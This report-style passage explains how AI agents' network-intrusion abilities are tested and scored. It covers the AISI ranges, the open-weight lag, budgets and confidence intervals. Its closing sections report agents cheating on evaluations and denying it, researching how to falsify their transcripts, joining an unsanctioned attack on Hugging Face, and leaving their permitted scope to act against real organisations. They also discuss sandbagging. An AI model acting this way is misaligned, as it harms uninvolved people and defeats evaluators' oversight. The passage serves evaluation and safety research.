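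GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten runs, according to the same post, though Digital Today gives two of ten, from AISI's earlier report. GPT-5.5 is close to the first version of Mythos Preview by either count, and also on tests of single skills. It solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest self-contained tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference The Decoder describes as within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%. One of these tasks was to work out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-5.5 did it in under 11 minutes, while AISI thinks a human expert could need about 12 hours.

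*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones by August, and that the best two did so in six and seven runs out of ten. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. If that average covers the two best models, their failed runs averaged 22 steps, which is as far as the first Mythos Preview got on average across all its runs, including the successful ones.

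The best models average 28.5 of the 32 steps on this range, so it won't distinguish between them for much longer. In April, AISI predicted that environments without defences would soon be too easy to separate the strongest models. It planned new ranges with hardened networks, active monitoring, and people or software responding to attacks.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy was the hardest range AISI had built by December 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

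The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate corporate, management and research parts. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists protections that include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that watches individual computers for signs of attack. AISI told the models only their objective, which was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

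AISI tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved | None | 11 of 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost to solve | – | $429 | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, fewer than the 100 million that AISI allows on The Last Ones.

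Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer, as Constantin reports. AISI also thinks the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both Astra models' cyber capability.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed, even on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve all twelve about 5% of the time, though a much lower rate is hard to reconcile with the result. No model in the August assessment had finished The Last Ones, a far easier range, more than seven times in ten.

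#### Why the missing route matters

The designers of The Last Ones placed a series of weaknesses that they know lead to the goal, and an agent has to find, use and connect them. Zero Energy has no such planned route. AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team writes in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Zero Energy is meant to test whether a model can discover and exploit a way through a network that experts have reviewed for security.

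In the Harrow Tiles network, for example, the evaluator knows about the password in the settings file, and an experienced agent has learned to search settings files. If the evaluator removed the password, updated the shop software, and closed every other gap that a team of experts could think of, the agent would have to find something the experts missed to reach the database. It might also have to work out how to exploit it, because there might be no ready-made method.

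According to AISI's technical report, which Zorz quotes, the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on cryptography and detailed knowledge of operating systems and network protocols. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

So Zero Energy tests planning and original security research together. An agent would probably fail if it planned well but couldn't discover a new technique, or if it discovered one but then lost track of what it was for. The range is a more realistic test of whether a model can take over a secured network, but it is worse at showing which ability a failed model lacked.

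Failure is also harder to interpret when there is no planted route. If all three models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they were too weak or the network had no way through. The Astra models' success shows that there was a way through, so GPT-5.6 Sol either didn't find it or couldn't follow it to the end. Partial progress is difficult to score too. AISI can say that Mythos Preview got 22 steps along a 32-step route because AISI laid out that route. On Zero Energy, AISI could record which hosts an agent captured, but it has no list of steps to count against.

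Success, on the other hand, is more convincing when the designers tried to leave no route to find. If an agent solves a range with a planted route, a sceptic can say that the designers made it too easy or that the agent recognised a standard exercise. Those objections are much weaker when no route was planted, though designers can still leave an easy opening by accident. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are some evidence that there was no very easy opening.

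#### From never to always

GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished. Their results were much closer on CyScenarioBench, where Irregular measured average success rates of 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

The two results are compatible. CyScenarioBench averages over ten scenarios, each with its own obstacles, so a better model gets past more of them and the average rises gradually. Zero Energy is a single network, so if it has one obstacle that Sol can't pass and Astra nearly always can, the success rate jumps from 0% to 100% even if Astra is only moderately better.

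For the same reason, the twelve runs on Zero Energy are strong evidence about that network but weaker evidence about other networks. GPT-6 Astra failed about 40% of the time on Irregular's scenarios, so it does not succeed at every multi-step intrusion. Testing on a second hardened range built by different people would tell us more than another twelve runs on Zero Energy.

#### The conditions of the test

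AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It warns in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results therefore do not reflect what the models do with their safeguards on, as in public use. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute used a version from before the public launch and ran its tests between 10 and 13 November.

The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team watched for alarms, and no person or AI system responded to an attack in progress. The range therefore covers only part of what AISI had planned in April. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team a long time to notice the attack.

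The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router in the range itself. AISI had meant the models to take over an outward-facing host before they could reach the protected services inside, but Zorz explains that the router let them reach those services directly. At Harrow, this would be like connecting to the office computer from the internet without first getting into the web server.

The runs are poor evidence that the models can break into a hardened network from outside, because the mistake meant they could skip that stage. They are better evidence that the models can go from internal access to full control, which The Last Ones also tests. Real companies misconfigure routers too, and an agent that notices such a mistake has done what an intruder would do, but the models still attacked a weaker network than the one the reviewers had approved. AISI could find out how much the mistake helped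 by correcting it and running the same models again.

Other conditions made the task easier than AISI would have liked. Some built-in Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Zero Energy is also small, has no real users, and runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

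Some differences between Zero Energy and a real company may have made the attack harder. For example, Zero Energy has none of the forgotten servers and old accounts that a company usually accumulates over twenty years. AISI also notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

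### How far behind are open-weight models?

The models that solved Zero Energy are closed, meaning that people can use them only through a service the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), so its developer can't monitor how people use it, ban anyone or withdraw it. Defenders therefore have some time to prepare between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it.

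AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates this delay at four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured six to ten months. AISI finds the closed model that performs about as well as a given open-weight model and counts the months between their release dates.

The four-month delay comes from tests of single skills. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, came out in June 2026 and matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 self-contained tasks. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a delay of just under seven months.

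The other open-weight model in the comparison, DeepSeek V4-Pro, must have been more than seven months behind the leading closed models on The Last Ones, which is longer than the estimate of four to seven months. On single skills, it matched a closed model released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and was not among the best models for cyber tasks even then.

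Both open-weight models were further behind on the range than on single skills. This fits Irregular's 2025 finding that models' ability on self-contained tasks can exceed their reliability across a network. However, AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than the single-skill results because it has many tasks but only a few ranges. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked a technical skill or failed to sustain its plan.

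GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. An agent that was steadily losing track of the attack would probably have slowed down earlier, so a single hard obstacle seems more likely. That obstacle could have been an exploit that GLM-5.2 couldn't write or a fact from step 4 that it had forgotten, and the step count would be the same in either case.

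The open-weight models were cheaper. At their developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if each had some chance of finishing, but not if V4-Pro can't get past a particular step.

#### Kimi K3

The Beijing company Moonshot AI released a newer model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it before its weights were public. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

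These are the average results on The Last Ones, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run:

| Model | Released | Weights | Runs completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest American models by August 2026 | – | Closed | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | Closed | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 0 of 10 | 16 |
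| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Open | None reported | 11 |

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 is significantly below the best closed models and above GLM-5.2, but they don't express the gap to closed models in months. By AISI's earlier method, Kimi K3 did slightly better than a closed model from five months before and clearly worse than one from three months before, so it probably trailed closed models by three to five months on this range. This is a rough estimate from ten runs per model.

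Kimi K3's single completed run of The Last Ones still matters because the four models that had already finished it were all closed. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. UK AISI and CAISI take the run as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own when directed to and given access.

Kimi K3 managed this even though it could not write a complete exploit on ExploitBench, the test based on flaws in Google's Chrome browser. It scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but did not get as far as running its own code in any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models ran their own code in 20 tasks on average. Taking over a weakly defended network evidently does not require that level of skill at writing exploits.

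The delay of three to five months on The Last Ones may not carry over to Zero Energy, a hardened network, because the models that solved Zero Energy had to develop new techniques. AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models but expects to test other developers' models later. To solve Zero Energy, an open-weight model would have to do better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved nothing there.

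The practical gap may be smaller than these scores suggest for someone who wants to misuse a model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. A weaker model that attempts the attack can be more useful to an intruder than a stronger one that refuses.

Developers can also widen the gap deliberately. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot announced in October 2026 that it had reduced the offensive cyber ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. This reduction could last longer than refusal training, which AISI says people with access to the weights can often reverse easily. To test this, an evaluator would have to try to train the ability back into the model and then run it on the same ranges.

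## What should a score count?

AISI described Claude Mythos Preview's first results on The Last Ones in several ways: three of ten runs completed, an average of 22 of the 32 steps, up to 100 million tokens per run, and a task length of 20 expert hours. These numbers answer different questions, and so do the other measures that evaluators use:

| Measure | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
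| Steps completed | How far along a known route did the agent get? | Steps differ in difficulty, and some networks have no known route |
| Milestones | Which major stages, such as the first foothold, did it get through? | The evaluator decides what counts as major |
| End-to-end completions | How often does it reach the final goal? | A near miss scores the same as no serious attempt |
| Success in at least one of *k* tries | Can it do this at all? | The score rises with *k* |
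| Expert hours | How long a job, in human terms, can it do? | A task that is slow for people may be easy for a model, or the reverse |
| Money or tokens | What does a success cost? | Prices change, and failures can be very cheap |

### Averages and partial credit

Agents with very different results can average 22 steps. Mythos Preview did so by finishing three runs and averaging about 17.7 steps in the other seven. The average would be the same for an agent that never finished but reached step 22 in all ten runs, or for one that finished six runs and got stuck at step 7 in the other four. The simplest remedy is to publish the result of every run.

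AISI's charts partly do this by shading the area between the worst and best runs. But the shading depends on the number of runs, and Mythos Preview had ten at the full budget while several older models had five. An agent that finishes 30% of its runs has about a 3% chance of finishing none in ten, but a 17% chance of finishing none in five. An older model's best run may therefore look worse partly because the model had fewer runs.

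Averages also give every step equal weight. Suppose the first 16 steps of a 20-hour attack take an expert 4 hours and the last 16 take 16 hours. An agent that reaches step 16 has completed half the steps but only a fifth of the work. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 suggests that the steps of The Last Ones are uneven too. Weighting each step by expert time would help only to the extent that expert time predicts how hard the step is for a model.

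Partial credit can reward actions that bring an agent no closer to its goal. Suppose an evaluator at Harrow Tiles gives one point for each position captured. An agent that captures the web server and the guest account gets two points, the same as one that captures the web server and the bookkeeper's account, but only the second agent is one move from the database. The evaluator could instead use a planning model to count the moves left on the shortest route to the database. Capturing the guest account would then earn nothing, because the agent would still be two moves away.

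Neither rule shows whether the agent understood what it found. An agent that opens the settings file has found the password in some sense, even if it never tries to log in with it.

### DeepRed: credit for checkpoints

DeepRed, the benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, gives partial credit on ten single-machine challenges. The researchers divided a published solution to each challenge into yes-or-no checkpoints, such as recovering a login or gaining administrator rights. The checkpoints record outcomes, so an agent gets credit whichever tool it used. Its score is the share of checkpoints it completed.

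Deciding which checkpoints an agent reached requires reading the logs, which took even a practised human up to an hour per run. The researchers automated this with two language models. One summarises the log, and the other compares the summary with the list of checkpoints.

To test the method, four people labelled 60 runs, with two people on each run. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Pairs of people averaged 0.78. The best pair of models, one summarizing and one judging, reached 0.72 against the human labels. Results depended heavily on the summaries. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote them, all four judging models did worse than chance, probably because the summaries omitted or garbled the evidence.

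In preliminary tests, no agent got the final flag in any of the ten challenges. A count of completions would have given them all zero. Checkpoints separated the models in the main experiment, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max averaged 35% and the weakest of the ten models averaged 5%. (The researchers set a price limit, which excluded some of the strongest models, so 35% is a poor guide to what the best agents could do.)

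A score of 20% could still come from either an agent that completes the easy early steps of every challenge or one that finishes two of ten challenges and makes no progress on the other eight. The first explanation is usually closer in DeepRed, because agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps and then tended to get lost.

The checkpoints also depend on the published solution. An agent that took control of a machine by another route could miss several of them. The researchers saw no such case in the runs they labelled by hand, and they recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each known route. Such lists can't be written for a range like Zero Energy, whose designers don't know any route.

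### How many successes count as "can do it"?

If a task counts as solved after one success in several tries, the score will include some lucky successes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) require at least two successes in five runs. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice.

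They call the share of tasks that meet this standard a model's reach. They report separately how often the model succeeds at tasks within its reach (reliability) and how many tokens it needs (efficiency). On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved on all three. The gains in reach and reliability came mostly on the harder tasks.

These probabilities assume that tries are independent, so they may be too high. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark based on past flaws in real software, found that agents that failed a task once overwhelmingly failed it again on a second try without guidance, because they tended to repeat their mistakes. An average success rate of 10% may then mean that an agent solves the same tenth of the tasks every time, and that extra tries add very little.

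Another objection is that a success is useful only if somebody can tell it apart from the failures. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that the difficulty of doing this limits the practical benefit of repeated attempts. This matters less in an intrusion, because an attacker at Harrow can see whether the customer records have arrived.

### Expert hours and time horizons

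METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced a measure based on human time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI applies the method to cyber tasks in four stages:

1. Evaluators give every task a length. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest.
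2. The model attempts each task several times.
3. Evaluators fit a curve to its success rate against task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve passes through 80%.

METR (2026) uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*). If *h* is four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour when *β* is 1 and two hours when *β* is 2. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different 80% horizons.

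AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's set.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to 4.7 months. Horizons grow about 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out.

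Other estimates of the doubling time are similar. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus's estimate of about three hours for the best models' horizon uses a 50% success rate, so it isn't comparable with AISI's 80% horizons.

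All of AISI's horizons come from self-contained tasks that test single skills. AISI had only two ranges when it made these estimates, too few to fit a curve. A ten-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent could complete a ten-hour intrusion across a network. Finishing The Last Ones also doesn't show that a model has a 20-hour horizon, because the range is a single task and its 20-hour length is an estimate.

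#### Where the task set runs out

Only six tasks in AISI's set are listed at eight hours or more, and the longest is listed at 12. AISI has few human timings for these six, so the listed lengths may be quite inaccurate. METR found that 80% of the estimates for its own tasks were within a factor of four of the true length. With that margin of error, a task listed at eight hours could take anywhere from two to 32. The longest estimates in such a list are also more likely to be too high than too low.

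A more basic problem is that the newest models rarely fail. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token limit. To find the task length at which success drops to 80%, the evaluator needs tasks long enough that models fail some attempts. Without them, the results give only a lower bound on the horizon.

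This is partly why AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit also lets AISI compare old and new models on equal terms, but the results understate what the new ones can do. Longer tasks would be a better solution, though expensive if human experts have to be timed on them.

The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the score. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results on software tasks and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because removing the short-task failures made the best-fitting curve steeper. The steeper curve also nearly doubled the 80% horizon.

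*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that the trend in horizons over time is more dependable than any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon together. This argument holds only if the token budget suits old and new models equally well.

### A score needs its budget

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. No model has completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported no completions, even for models that can take over the whole network with a larger budget.

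AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate of about 5 points per doubling, another 5 points would take a budget of 100 million tokens.

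Time horizons also depend on the token budget. In July 2026, AISI put the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the previous year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

Both horizons need some caution. The 14-hour horizon is longer than any task AISI reported in May, so the curve extends beyond the data unless AISI has since added longer tasks. The two-hour horizon looks low for models that solve eight-hour tasks within the same limit. Failures on shorter tasks may be lowering it, as they did for Opus 4.6's 80% horizon in METR's example.

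McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had both levelled off on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens. Even one extra step in one of five runs during the second half of the budget would have counted as continued growth. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early in the attack, while Mythos Preview levelled off near the maximum score. A larger budget alone would probably not have helped the stalled runs.

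*CT0* (2026), which presents a model built for cybersecurity, argues that a Cybench score reported without a budget reflects the budget as much as the model. Scores also depend on the test's rules. In the two cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the agent got automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, so it could keep trying after a wrong answer.

#### Counting money

Tokens from different models have different prices, so some evaluators count money instead of tokens. Irregular proposes cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI explains that this cost is high when the budget is too small for the agent to succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget that minimizes cost per success is a reasonable choice for evaluators and attackers.

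In one successful attempt, a model found the five-step route through AISI's own research platform for under £150 in tokens. The whole project, which compared several models, used under £1,000. An attacker who didn't know which model would succeed might have to pay closer to £1,000.

Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, scored the same Cybench runs under two spending limits. DeepSeek v4 Flash succeeded in 76.1% of attempts with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and in 86.4% with $2.10. Their totals imply that the average cost of a success rose from about $0.34 to $0.48, but each additional success cost about $1.53. (They publish $1.03 and $1.45 per solved challenge. Those figures are three times as high because they divide the cost of three rounds of attempts by the average number of successes in one round.)

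A model can also have a low cost per success because it refuses most attempts. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and solved the other 11. Its success rate was only 9.4%, but it had the lowest cost per success of any model Kassianik and colleagues tested, because a refusal costs almost nothing.

### How much can ten runs show?

Any of these scores is uncertain when it comes from only a few runs. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. The simplest textbook formula works badly for small samples. After 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if failure were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* runs, with *z* = 1.96, it is

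(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

These are the intervals for some of the range results:

| Model and range | Runs completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
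| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

Opus 4.6 failed all ten runs, but a model that finishes one run in four could also do so by chance. An attacker who ran such a model a few dozen times would probably succeed, so zero completions in ten runs is weak evidence of safety.

Narrower intervals take many more runs. Measuring a success rate of about 30% to within 10 percentage points takes around 80 runs. At the $85 that AISI gives for a full run with Opus 4.6, 80 runs would cost about $6,800 for one model on one range. In 2026 AISI released optstop, which keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. Such a tool would run more tests on a model that has finished three of ten runs than on one that has finished all twelve of its runs.

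## Can the results be trusted?

More runs make a score more precise, but they don't remove bias. If an agent looks up the answers in some runs or refuses to attack in most of them, even a thousand runs won't accurately measure its ability to plan intrusions.

A developer may pay for protections that its model doesn't need if the score is too high, or release a dangerous model without them if the score is too low.

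### Scores that are too high

An agent can sometimes get the flag without using the skill the evaluator wanted to measure. AISI calls this cheating, by which it means taking a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules. The label doesn't imply that the model intended to deceive anyone.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had examined tried to cheat on some cyber tasks. CyberScoop lists the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, or probed the test software for the answer.

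AISI counted these attempts with a monitor, a language model that reads the full record of a run and flags rule-breaking. The monitor misses some cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

An attempt raises the score only if it works, the evaluator doesn't notice, and the agent would otherwise have failed. If the monitor caught every case, cheating could have added at most 14.1 points to GPT-5.4's success rate, and it probably added far fewer. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes, and knows of no successful cheat in those results. (It could hardly know of one that its reviewers had missed.)

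CAISI has published figures for cheats that did count as successes, from a search of its past transcripts that Hamin and Edelman described in late 2025. In at least 0.3% of Cybench runs, agents succeeded by finding flags or walkthroughs online. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit publicly known flaws. In at least 4.8% of runs on an internal version of it, agents crashed the target server without exploiting the intended flaw, and the automated grader accepted the crash as a success.

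If an agent appears to solve 20% of its tasks, and 4.8% of all its runs are false successes, about a quarter of its apparent successes are false.

Cheating can also distort comparisons between models. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tries to cheat, and thinks differences in how often models cheat depend largely on training. Two models with the same raw score may therefore have different scores once an evaluator removes the cheats. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

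Asking the agent what it did doesn't reliably reveal cheating. When AISI asked, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which is one reason Hamin and Edelman recommend stating them clearly in the task. The models' written reasoning was not much more reliable, since it often didn't mention the cheating.

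#### Published solutions

Contamination means that an agent has access to a task's solution, either from the model's training data or by finding it during the run. Public puzzles are especially prone to contamination because people who solve them often post write-ups.

An agent without internet access can't look up a solution, but it could still remember one. GPT-6 Astra did something close to this on ExploitBench when it recalled an old flaw. CAISI's figure of 0.3% for Cybench covers only solutions that agents found online, so it doesn't measure how much memory helped.

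Private tasks, such as CyScenarioBench's, protect against both problems as long as they stay private. Challenges with no known solution, such as FrontierCyber's, also protect against both.

Evaluators who use public targets can disguise them, as the CheckMate researchers did with their 120 applications. If someone had published a guide to the Harrow Tiles network, an evaluator could rename the company, relabel its software and move the password to a different file, then run the same agent on both versions. If the agent finished 70% of runs on the original and 50% on the disguised version, recognition would be a likely explanation for the 20-point difference. If the disguise also made the attack harder, the comparison would overstate the effect of recognition.

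The record of a run can also expose contamination. At Harrow, an agent that uses the delivery login without opening the file that holds it must have got it from somewhere else. An evaluator with a planning model of the range could automate this check by requiring every fact an agent uses to appear earlier in its transcript. The check would produce some false alarms, because a correctly guessed weak password looks the same as a remembered one. It also wouldn't work well on a range with no planned route, such as Zero Energy.

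All such checks assume that the transcript is accurate. That assumption became harder to rely on in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents working on the ExploitGym benchmark joined an unsanctioned attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and found that agents had also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts. Evaluators therefore need to keep a record of each run where the agent can't reach it.

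### Scores that are too low

Refusals are the simplest cause of a low score. In a test by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 9.4% of all its attempts on Cybench, but in 100% of the attempts it didn't refuse.

The first figure measures what a person gets from the model as configured for that test. The second is meant to measure what the model can do when it does not refuse, but it may be too high because a model may refuse some kinds of task more often than others. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals in AgentCyberRange cause the same problem. A careful evaluator reports both rates and the number of refusals.

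Developers also put safeguards around a model, such as classifiers, which are separate filters that block dangerous requests or actions. Anthropic replayed three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked all three (Anthropic (2026) describes the incidents themselves in detail). An evaluator who left such filters on would record a failure and learn very little about the model's skill.

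AISI tests models without safeguards, as it did on Zero Energy. The resulting score is a better estimate of what an intruder could do after stealing the model or getting past its filters, but it overstates what most people could do with the public version.

Weak scaffolds and small budgets also lower scores, as Booz Allen's test of Claude Sonnet 5 and the results on The Last Ones show. These limits can only make a model look less capable than it is, so failures with many poor scaffolds don't prove that it lacks an ability that one good scaffold could demonstrate. An evaluator can gain some confidence in a result by improving the scaffold and raising the budget until the score stops rising, although someone else may still find a better scaffold later.

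A broken task will also make an agent look incapable. AISI accidentally set one cyber task that was impossible to solve. If the agent had given up, its scores of zero might have been the only sign of the fault. Instead, it kept looking for a way to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

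#### Could a model fail on purpose?

A model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, to avoid restrictions that a high score would trigger. There seems to be no published case of sandbagging in a cyber test, whereas evaluators have seen refusals and weak scaffolds many times.

There is some evidence that models could sandbag. A model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running untrusted software) had identified AISI by name and inferred who one of the human operators was, despite countermeasures. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Neither agent was sandbagging, but a model that can both recognise a test and change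 its answers to suit the audience has many of the abilities it would need to sandbag.

AISI has also tested ten methods for detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, in which one team looks for behaviour that another has hidden in a model. For now, an evaluator's best clue may be an odd pattern of scores, such as failing easy tasks but solving harder ones of the same kind. Sandbagging can't explain a high score, so it gives no reason to doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra could take over the Zero Energy network.

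### When a test reaches real people

AISI's evaluators used to test what a model could do by removing its safeguards, giving it a difficult target and leaving it connected to the internet. In July 2026 this led to attacks on people who had nothing to do with the test.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges, with seven models. In ten of the runs, an agent left its permitted scope and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. The report gives the run totals for the two models involved, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's:

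| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm. It admits that some came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on alert people, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent.

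Mythos 5 left its scope in 21% of its runs, but this is not a good estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The ten runs were not independent, because most of the activity came from one agent's sustained effort and some later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind.

#### Why it happened

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, so this was not an escape from a sandbox. OpenAI (2026) explains that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but didn't cover how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The error can't fully explain this behavior, since agents also left their scope in runs where they had everything they needed.

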